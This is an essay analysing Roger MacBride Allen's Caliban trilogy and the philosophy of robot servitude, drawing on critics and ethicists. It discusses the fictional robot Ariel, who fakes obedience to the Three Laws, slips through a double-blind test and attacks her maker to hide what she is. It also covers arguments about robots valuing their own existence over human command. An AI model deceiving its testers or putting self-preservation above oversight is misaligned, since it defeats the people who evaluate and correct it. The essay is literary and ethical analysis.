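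By day Caliban sees robots carrying things, opening doors and walking behind people, which nobody seems to find strange. A tiny woman orders him out of her way and hits him on the shoulder with her cane. She can't hurt him and he could easily hurt her, yet she is plainly sure he won't. He steps aside because a crowd is gathering, and decides to copy the other robots from then on. The disguise is poor because he doesn't know the laws that make them act as they do.

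A drunk member of a Settler gang orders Caliban to shoot himself. Caliban speaks aloud for the first time, in a deep and commanding voice. When the gang attacks, he fights back, injures several of them and escapes. TV Tropes suggests that this early experience helped make him choosy about orders. He will carry one out only if he thinks it serves some purpose.

The police, meanwhile, have trouble believing that such a robot exists. Two identical trails of robot footprints lead away from Leving, and her wound fits the arm of a standard Leving Labs body. Kresh and Donald still consider whether a human attacked her while wearing robot-shaped shoes and swinging a spare robot arm, or operated an empty robot body by remote control. Tonya Welton, the Settlers' leader, tells them that a robot is the simplest explanation. If manufacturers built every car without a reverse gear, she argues, somebody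 could still build a car that had one. Donald replies that even if the perfect safety of robots is a myth, Spacers need the myth, because they could not live with such powerful machines without trusting them.

Once the police start hunting a red robot, other robots are at risk too. One officer shoots a harmless green maintenance robot and protests that he is colour-blind. Caliban has to evade the police without letting his power cell run down, which would leave him helpless. Kresh and Donald finally go after him in a storm. Kresh sees the solution when Welton, during the search in the desert, mistakes another robot's footprints for Caliban's. If two robots can leave the same tracks, the second trail of blood from the laboratory need not be Caliban's either.

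### How Ariel passed as a Three-Law robot

Welton keeps her own robot, Ariel, mainly for show, because Spacers are uneasy around anyone who goes out without a robot. On the night of the attack, Ariel stands behind Welton in Kresh's aircar while the two humans discuss the case. Kresh hardly notices her, since to him robots don't count. The next day she is in a niche in Welton's office, apparently on standby, while Welton explains why the attacker could be a robot.

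Ariel being on standby is a clue. Kresh has never heard of a robot that switches itself to standby whenever it likes, because a robot on standby can't rescue anyone or take orders. Welton says she lets Ariel sleep if Ariel wants to. Kresh decides that Welton must once have said something that Ariel took as an order, and he drops the subject.

Ariel's post with Welton was nearly ideal for an impostor. Ariel had learned the Three Laws in the laboratory, so unlike Caliban she knew exactly what to imitate. Welton asked almost nothing of her and saw nothing odd in a robot that slept when it chose. Spacers would have recognized this as strange, but they rarely paid attention to her.

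Ariel came out of a double-blind test, in which neither the subjects nor the observers know which subject is which, so nobody's expectations can influence the results. The laboratory's procedure relied on strict orders, but a No Law robot can appear to accept an order and then do something else.

The blinding made this harder to catch, because testers who didn't know they were watching a robot without laws weren't on their guard and had only the robots' labels and behaviour to go by. If the No Law robot behaved well and, say, changed places with a Three-Law robot, the records would be wrong and nobody would have a reason to check them. Locked doors and tamper-proof serial numbers would have been safer than orders.

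### The training blaster

Donald identifies Ariel before Kresh does. When they set out after Caliban, he suggests that Kresh take a training blaster, which imitates the beam of a real one but does no damage. Kresh can't see why he would want it. Later he uses it to pretend to shoot a human in front of Ariel. A Three-Law robot would have jumped in front of the gun before he had finished squeezing the trigger, but Ariel puts her own safety first and reacts too late.

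Dunn wonders whether the test proves enough, since a robot that fails to jump might only be a New Law robot, which has no duty to rescue anybody. He concludes that Ariel's late imitation of the old First Law showed she was hiding something. That seems right, and a New Law robot could not have hit Leving anyway. The test still shows only what kind of robot Ariel is, so the case that she was the attacker also has to rest on the other evidence. Susan Calvin's first test in "Little Lost Robot" worked on the same principle, but Nestor 10 saw through it and jumped when the other robots did. Ariel had no other robots to hide among and no time to think.

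Dunn identified the culprit about a hundred pages before Kresh did, as soon as the double-blind test came up. He could not think of a motive, though he found the solution made sense once Kresh revealed it. The obvious motive is concealment, since Leving was one of the few people who could have recognised a No Law robot, and Ariel had a great deal to lose if Leving ever looked at that test again.

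Ariel's exposure clears Caliban. When *Inferno* opens, about a year later, he is living openly as a robot without laws.

### Why doesn't Caliban kill people?

Many Infernals assume that a robot with nothing to stop it from committing murder must be a psychopath. Caliban replies that everyone knows what he is, so if he killed someone without a very good reason, the police would probably track him down and shoot him.

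This is a sensible thing to tell frightened people, who only have to believe that he wants to stay alive, not that he is good. It is much weaker as a moral principle, because it doesn't rule out a murder that nobody could trace to him, and it doesn't specify what a very good reason would be. The same kind of reasoning kept him away from the laboratory on his first night, so this evidence suggests he hasn't developed much.

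His argument with Prospero in *Inferno* suggests another possible reason. Caliban believes that humans have souls. He isn't sure what a soul is, but he is certain that he and other robots don't have one. He says humans have "something vital, alive, at the center of their beings", while robots have no passion. If he is right, killing a human destroys something that robots don't have.

But it is hard to be certain that you lack something you can't describe, and Caliban is a bad example of his own theory. According to that theory, a robot without laws should care only about himself and his programming. Yet Caliban spent his first night walking around Hades in wonder, delighted even by a dying lawn. In *Utopia* he gives himself up to the police in the hope of protecting the New Law robots from mobs, then flies into the path of a comet to rescue a man he loathes. These acts fit his theory only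 if Leving programmed him to do that sort of thing.

### One design, two robots

Ariel and Caliban both have gravitonic brains without laws. Ariel nearly kills the head of the laboratory that made them, while Kresh eventually trusts Caliban with a man's life. Having no laws made Ariel's attack possible but can't fully explain it.

Kind treatment doesn't explain the difference between Ariel and Caliban. Welton indulged Ariel, whereas the people Caliban met hit him with a cane and told him to shoot himself. Knowing the Three Laws didn't help Ariel either. She learned them as a part to play, which made her a better liar, while Caliban had to find his own reasons for what he did.

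Secrecy better explains the difference between Caliban and Ariel. Caliban's practical reason for not killing applies only to a robot that everybody knows about. Once Kresh had cleared him, he was safest if he behaved well in full view. Ariel was safe only while nobody knew what she was, which gave her a reason to attack anyone who might find out. If the laboratory had run a better test, she would have had no secret to protect and might have been harmless.

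This makes Ariel sound more like a victim than she was, because a frightened impostor could have run away instead of hitting Leving from behind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says Caliban has complete free will and develops his own ethics. If he is responsible for behaving well, Ariel is presumably responsible for her violence. Allen seems to agree, since he gives both robots the same freedom and doesn't let either blame the design. Two robots are not many to generalise from, though, and Leving never got to run her experiment on Caliban as planned.

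### Prospero or Beddle?

In *Utopia*, Caliban finds Ironhead leader Simcor Beddle held captive by Prospero, caught between Prospero's bomb and the approaching comet. Caliban regards both Beddle and Prospero as evil. Beddle had set out to blow up the New Law robots' city before they could all leave, and Prospero has killed some of those robots. Prospero wants Caliban to shoot Beddle for him. Caliban can save only one of them, and he kills Prospero.

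A robot would have had to rescue Beddle under the Three Laws, but not under the New Laws. Caliban has no laws and rescues him, but he has to find his own reasons for doing so.

TV Tropes explains that Caliban saves the one who has not been proven willing to kill his own kind. Taken as a rule, this is rather strange. It treats Beddle's plan to destroy a city of robots as less serious because Beddle isn't a robot, and Caliban breaks the rule by applying it, since Prospero is a robot like him.

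The way the victims died provides a better argument. Prospero hated the Three-Law robots he shot in the back of the head, but he didn't hate the New Law robots he killed the same way, which suggests that he has begun to enjoy killing. Someone who enjoys killing is likely to kill again, even among those he claims to lead.

Prudence doesn't explain the choice well. The comet was about to destroy the scene, so the police would have had little chance of proving that Caliban had killed Beddle. Caliban can lie, so he could have flown home and said he got there too late.

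Caliban may have been thinking of the New Law robots' safety, but saving Beddle could have helped or harmed them. Beddle's death would make people angry at them, and the police might still work out who had kidnapped him. But if he survived, he could tell the whole planet that the kidnapper was a New Law robot and keep trying to exterminate them, though it would help their case that a robot had saved him.

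Affection for Beddle can't explain Caliban's choice either. He might have acted for the sake of Leving, whom he still met from time to time, or for Kresh, who would otherwise have to live with having dropped a comet on a man. That could explain why he set out, but it is a less convincing explanation of what he did once he was in the room, because he had a history with Prospero too. The two had gone together to ask Governor Grieg to free the New Law robots, and both had been suspects in his murder.

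Ethics is the best explanation of the three. Caliban judges his old ally by what that ally has done, and he saves Beddle, an enemy who can only harm him. But if Caliban still thinks that only humans have souls, he may have saved Beddle simply for being human, which would be close to following Asimov's First Law.

### The names from *The Tempest*

Leving names her custom-built robots after Shakespeare's characters. In *The Tempest*, Prospero is an exiled duke and magician who has taken over an island. He has enslaved Caliban, who already lived there, and commands Ariel, a spirit who serves him in return for a promise of freedom.

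Allen's Ariel only pretends to serve, whereas Shakespeare's obeys Prospero, keeps asking for his freedom and gets it at the end. Shakespeare's Ariel also persuades Prospero to show mercy to his prisoners by saying that he would pity them if he were human. Allen's Ariel, who isn't human either, fails Kresh's test because she doesn't rush to help a person in danger.

Shakespeare's Caliban, whom the other characters call a monster, offers to serve a drunken butler and plots with him to murder Prospero, but the plot fails. Allen's Caliban, whom the Infernals also take for a monster, refuses a drunk's order early in the first book. In the third book he does kill Allen's Prospero, and this saves a human being.

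Allen's Prospero begins as a captive on an island and later rules a city of exiles. Like Shakespeare's duke of the same name, he gets his enemy into his power and arranges events from out of sight, but the duke forgives his enemies and gives up his magic. Leving, who made and named the robots, is probably the trilogy's closest counterpart to the duke.

Caliban is named after Shakespeare's slave, but nobody can command him, while Prospero, named after the slave's master, is still bound by the four New Laws. Prospero's laws prevent him from shooting Beddle, so he has to ask Caliban to do it, and Caliban is free to refuse.

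## Are the New Law robots free, or servants under milder rules?

In a review of *Caliban*, Dunn wrote that the New Laws make robots "more free, and less slave". They clearly do, but a robot could be much less of a slave than Donald and still not be free.

### The case that they are free

A New Law robot can refuse a pointless job, and nobody can order it to die. When no human needs its cooperation, it can pursue its own aims, as the robots did when they built a city no human had asked for.

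The New Laws restrict the robots much as ordinary laws restrict people. A reader reviewing *Isaac Asimov's Utopia* on LibraryThing argues that Allen's different robots raise the same problems as people, who are more or less bound by law and custom. The New First Law forbids roughly what every criminal code forbids, and it requires less than some codes do. In France, it is a crime to leave someone in danger if you could safely have helped, but the New First Law doesn't require a robot to help.

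A New Law robot may still be free even though the First Law stops it from knowingly injuring anyone, while people can choose to break the law. Plenty of decent people could not bring themselves to kill a stranger, and we don't consider them less free for it, even though their conscience came from genes and upbringing before they could agree to it.

This comparison works better for some robots than for others. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared a drug addict who is happy to be addicted with one who wishes his craving did not move him. Someone who could never kill is usually glad of it, like the first addict. Prospero is more like the second. He wants Simcor Beddle dead but can't do the killing himself, so to him the First Law is an unwelcome compulsion. A New Law robot with no wish to hurt anyone might never notice it had a First Law.

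### The case that they are servants

Leving fixed the New Law robots' laws before the robots existed, so they never consented to them. This objection is weak by itself, because nobody consents in advance to their own nature. It is stronger because the laws serve humans. Humans built the robots for a job, and Leving's Second Law makes them useful to humans, whereas nobody gave people a conscience in order to put them to work.

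The laws also give humans no duties to the robots in return. A New Law robot facing a determined mob can only hide or run.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A slave whose master is kind and rarely gives orders is therefore still unfree. Caliban's warning to Prospero about human sufferance rests on the same idea. By this standard the robots in Valhalla aren't free, even though they can go years without hearing an order.

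Caliban isn't free by this standard either, because humans could destroy him just as easily. So removing all of a robot's built-in laws wouldn't be enough to free it. The robots would need ordinary legal rights, such as the right to take an attacker to court, and Leving can't program those into a robot's brain.

### Anderson's argument from Asimov and Kant

Scholars who compare the Three Laws to slavery have written mostly about Asimov. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson makes one of the clearest arguments in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007). She concludes that the Three Laws are a poor basis for machine ethics whether or not robots matter morally. It runs roughly like this:

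1. If an intelligent robot has moral standing, it is wrong to make it a slave, which is what the Three Laws do.
2. If it has none, people still have a reason to treat it with respect. Kant thought that animals had no standing of their own, but that people who are cruel to them become harder towards other people. The same could happen with robots that resemble us.
3. Strictly speaking, the Three Laws neither permit nor forbid humans to do anything. But without other rules, people will naturally take them as permission to treat robots however they like.
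4. So the Three Laws are unacceptable in either case.

Anderson argues that people should treat such robots respectfully even if Kant were right that they would have no rights, a view she isn't endorsing. Her example is Andrew, the robot hero of Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", who wants to be free. In *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011), she argues that Asimov himself rejected the laws in that story. She adds that a human weakness makes people feel the need to enslave intelligent robots, and that a machine like Andrew could well be more ethical than most people.

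Applying Anderson's argument to the New Laws goes beyond what she claimed, because she was not writing about Allen's robots. The New Laws do better than the Three Laws on the first step, since a robot that can refuse orders is not a slave in the usual sense. But Andrew would still have a job he could never quit if he had to cooperate with humans for as long as he existed.

On Kant's point, people might become more polite to a servant who can say no. But the New Laws, like the Three Laws, impose no duties on humans, so the people who beat up robots could keep doing it and grow more callous. This part of the argument depends on people who are cruel to robots becoming cruel to other people, which may not happen, since somebody could shout at a robot all day and still be kind to his children.

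Anderson also discusses the view that only beings capable of behaving morally can have rights. She thinks this is too strict, because young children have rights long before they have duties. New Law robots, by contrast, have had duties since they were switched on but have no rights. They would arguably qualify for rights even under the strict view, because working out how to cooperate takes moral judgement.

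### Blum's argument that the laws undo themselves

In *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition* (2016), Paul Richard Blum, a philosopher at Loyola University Maryland, takes the comparison further by likening the Three Laws to the slave laws of Britain's American colonies. Both exist to keep a system of forced labour working, but he thinks the Three Laws can't do it.

A good robot servant has to notice problems, get around them and keep itself in working order. The Third Law therefore requires it to preserve itself, though only as far as this suits humans. But a machine that looks after itself needs some notion of a self, and may then wonder why its existence should depend on someone else's interests.

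Blum's main example is Asimov's story "Robot Dreams", in which a robot called Elvex dreams that robots have only one law, to protect their own existence. In the dream a man appears and says "Let my people go". When Elvex reveals that he was the man, Susan Calvin destroys him. Blum concludes that the laws give robots the agency that makes them unfit for slavery, and that slavery is "logically impossible".

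That is too strong, because slavery existed for thousands of years. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that slaveholders depend on the judgement of people they treat as having none, and that some of those people will use it to resist.

Blum does not discuss Allen either, and his argument has mixed implications for the New Laws. Leving removed one of the conflicts Blum identifies, because human orders no longer outrank a robot's survival. But she also gave her robots more of a self to defend, with free time and likes of their own, and they must still cooperate with humans indefinitely. If Blum is right, the New Laws should break down sooner than the Three Laws.

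In the trilogy, New Law robots start running away within about a year, whereas Three-Law robots have served the Spacers for centuries. But that long service is also evidence against Blum's argument. Donald, a Three-Law robot, disobeys Kresh to save a human being and shows no sign of dreaming about his own freedom.

### Is it wrong to build a willing servant?

Donald seems to want to serve, which raises a different problem. If a robot is content with its work, it is hard to say who the victim is.

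Petersen thinks there may be nothing wrong with robot servitude, and he defends even the controversial case of designing intelligent robots to want to do what humans need done. Opponents reply that it would then also be acceptable to engineer humans eager to serve, which most people find horrifying. Petersen answers that few ethical theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the few available explanations don't apply to robots.

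An engineered servant can't easily complain that his makers should have given him different desires, because they would then have made someone else. This difficulty comes from population ethics, which deals with choices about who will exist.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, also defends robot servants, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she explains that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", and she thinks a robot can be a servant without being a person. She also warns there that treating robots as human dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility.

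Bryson agrees that nobody should own a being that matters morally. But Bryson (2015) points out in *Clones Should Not Be Slaves* that whoever manufactures something will end up owning it, so manufacturers should not make such beings. She would presumably tell Leving to build a good pump controller and leave out whatever makes Prospero want a city. This is sensible advice to a designer, but it can't help the robots on Purgatory, because they already exist.

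In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that a machine with no morally relevant difference from a human would deserve similar consideration. Its makers would probably owe it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents owe more to their own child. A line from *Utopia*, quoted by a LibraryThing reader, expresses a similar sense of responsibility. It is bad enough to be able to do little for your own creations, but "worse when they expected even less".

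In a later chapter, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that an AI with the moral standing of a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers might selfishly impose. They particularly worry that people will build minds that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators.

Other philosophers share their conclusion. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) that designing such servants would violate their autonomy. Bartek Chomanski holds in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) that it would be unethical to program human-level machines to be obedient servants.

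None of these philosophers was writing about Inferno, but by Schwitzgebel and Garza's standard, Donald's design is worse than Prospero's, even though Donald is happier. He would destroy himself to save almost any human in danger and seems unable to wish for anything else. The New Law robots have a duty to preserve themselves and some room for values of their own, so their discontent partly reflects a more respectful design. They still can't give up the duty to cooperate, however much they come to dislike it.

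Purgatory is hard to defend on any of these views. Petersen's argument for willing servants doesn't justify confining robots that want to leave, and Bryson would object to owning them if they matter morally at all. Someone could argue that the planet's survival justified Purgatory as an emergency measure, but they would be defending forced labour.

### Rustbacks and runaway slaves

TV Tropes compares the smuggling of robots off Purgatory to the Underground Railroad, which helped enslaved people escape from the American South before the Civil War. But many people on the Railroad risked prison because they believed slavery was wrong, and few of Allen's smugglers have that motive.

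One LibraryThing reader of *Inferno* calls the New Law robots "the new slaves", exploited in return for a chance at freedom later, and notes that exploiting them is a crime. This description fits the smuggling trade better than the official work on Purgatory, where nobody offered the robots freedom. It also sounds more like debt bondage, in which migrants work to pay off their passage, than like the Railroad.

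The slur "rustback" suggests migration too, since "wetback" originally referred to people who waded or swam across the Rio Grande. TV Tropes questions how anyone on Inferno would know three-thousand-year-old slang from a planet they have largely forgotten. The joke still works for the reader because the robots also cross water to reach a place where they aren't allowed to live.

Whether the robots are more like migrants or fugitive slaves affects how Inferno should treat those it catches. A government may have some right to send home a migrant who has entered illegally, but sending a fugitive slave back is a serious wrong. The range restrictors make the robots look more like fugitives, because the devices were meant to stop the robots from leaving as well as to keep the mainland free of them.

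The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required the return of people who escaped slavery in the United States. Blum contrasts it with the fictional ruling in Andrew's case, where a judge finds that nobody may deny freedom to an object with a mind advanced enough to understand freedom and want it. Blum thinks such a ruling would have overthrown the Act. It would surely have freed Prospero too, since he talks about freedom so often.

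Valhalla resembles the maroon communities that escaped slaves founded in forests, swamps and mountains across the Americas. Palmares, in Brazil, survived for most of the seventeenth century before colonial forces destroyed it. Its people relied on difficult terrain for protection, as the robots do. They also had kings, so there is some precedent for Prospero's rule over a city of fugitives.

Allen had already written about slavery in his novel *Orphan of Creation* (1988). According to the SF Encyclopedia, a Black anthropologist in the novel finds the bones of australopithecines, early relatives of humans, that slave traders had brought to America. Bisson thought the book explored the connected moral problems of slavery and animal experiments. In both that book and the trilogy, owners can excuse their treatment of the workers on the grounds that the workers aren't human.

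### Does Prospero's crime weaken the case for emancipation?

Prospero's crimes in *Utopia* are a poor reason to deny the other New Law robots their freedom. A community should not be punished for its leader's crimes, especially when some of his victims were its own members.

But people have reasoned this way. In 1831 Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia that killed more than fifty white people. The state legislature debated gradual emancipation, rejected it and tightened the restrictions on Black people, including those who were free.

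In *Inferno*, Prospero and Caliban argue about what entitles anyone to freedom, as The Science Fiction Review mentions. If robots have to earn freedom by behaving well, Prospero's crime weakens their case. But if a mind that understands and wants freedom is enough, the crime shows only that he belongs in prison after a fair trial, like a human murderer.

Allen still chose to make the robots' leader a villain, and readers get to know few other New Law robots. Petersen observes in *Designing People to Serve* that robot fiction almost always combines the fantasy of intelligent servants with guilt about slavery, and that the guilt often appears as fear of a violent uprising. Prospero fits this pattern, since he begins as a sympathetic rebel and ends as the kind of robot the Ironheads had warned about. A reader who disliked the New Law robots from the start could finish *Utopia* feeling vindicated.

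Caliban has no laws at all, yet he stops Prospero, which makes it harder to read the trilogy as a warning against freedom. But he stops him by killing a rebel to save a man who wanted to exterminate the robots. A reviewer of *Inferno* on Goodreads found some of his earlier conversations with Prospero painful to read, because Caliban seems to have absorbed humans' prejudice against robots and half believes humans are superior. Emancipation would be bleak if humans trusted only the robots who believed this.

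### How reviewers judged the idea and the books

Publishers Weekly liked the theme of servitude and said Caliban's search for an identity beyond serving humans helped keep the first novel interesting. Readers have disagreed about how well Allen used the idea. In a 2024 Goodreads review of *Inferno*, George Kasnic complained that the book mentions the New Laws several times without examining their contradictions, and that Caliban and Prospero are only supporting characters. That same year, Todd Ewing preferred *Inferno* to *Caliban* because it spent less time debating the Three Laws.

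Kasnic has a point about *Inferno*, which makes the robots' freedom central to the planet's politics but devotes most of its pages to investigating the governor's shooting.

The books have had a fairly warm reception. On Goodreads, about 71 per cent of some 4,500 ratings for *Caliban* are four or five stars, and about a quarter as many people have rated *Inferno*, with similar results. On LibraryThing, one reader considered *Caliban* the best robot mystery since Asimov's *The Naked Sun*, while another found the writing competent but saw "no spark of creativity".

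Professional critics mostly thought the trilogy was good, though they didn't much respect novels set in another author's universe. Bisson thought Allen's ideas and strong views raised *Inferno* above other books in Asimov's universe, but recommended it mainly for a long train journey or a Spanish beach. Silver, who also disliked such "sharecropping", ranked the novels among the best examples he had seen. He thought they surpassed Asimov's robot novels in some ways because Allen planned an overall plot from the beginning. His main complaint was that Allen reminds readers of the Three Laws on almost every page.

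The SF Encyclopedia gives *Caliban* one sentence and describes Allen's Hunted Earth novels as potentially more interesting. According to Author Wars, a bibliographic site, Damien Broderick reviewed it for *The New York Review of Science Fiction* in November 1993, so *Caliban* did get some attention from the field's more serious critics.

Scholars have written very little about the trilogy. Anderson and Blum both discuss robots as slaves, but neither lists Allen in their references. Philosophers looking for an example are more likely to turn to Asimov himself than to a tie-in novel. Other novelists don't seem to have done much with the New Laws either. One LibraryThing reader regretted that nobody had followed up Allen's ideas, but thought it was probably for the best, given the quality of most Asimov tie-ins.
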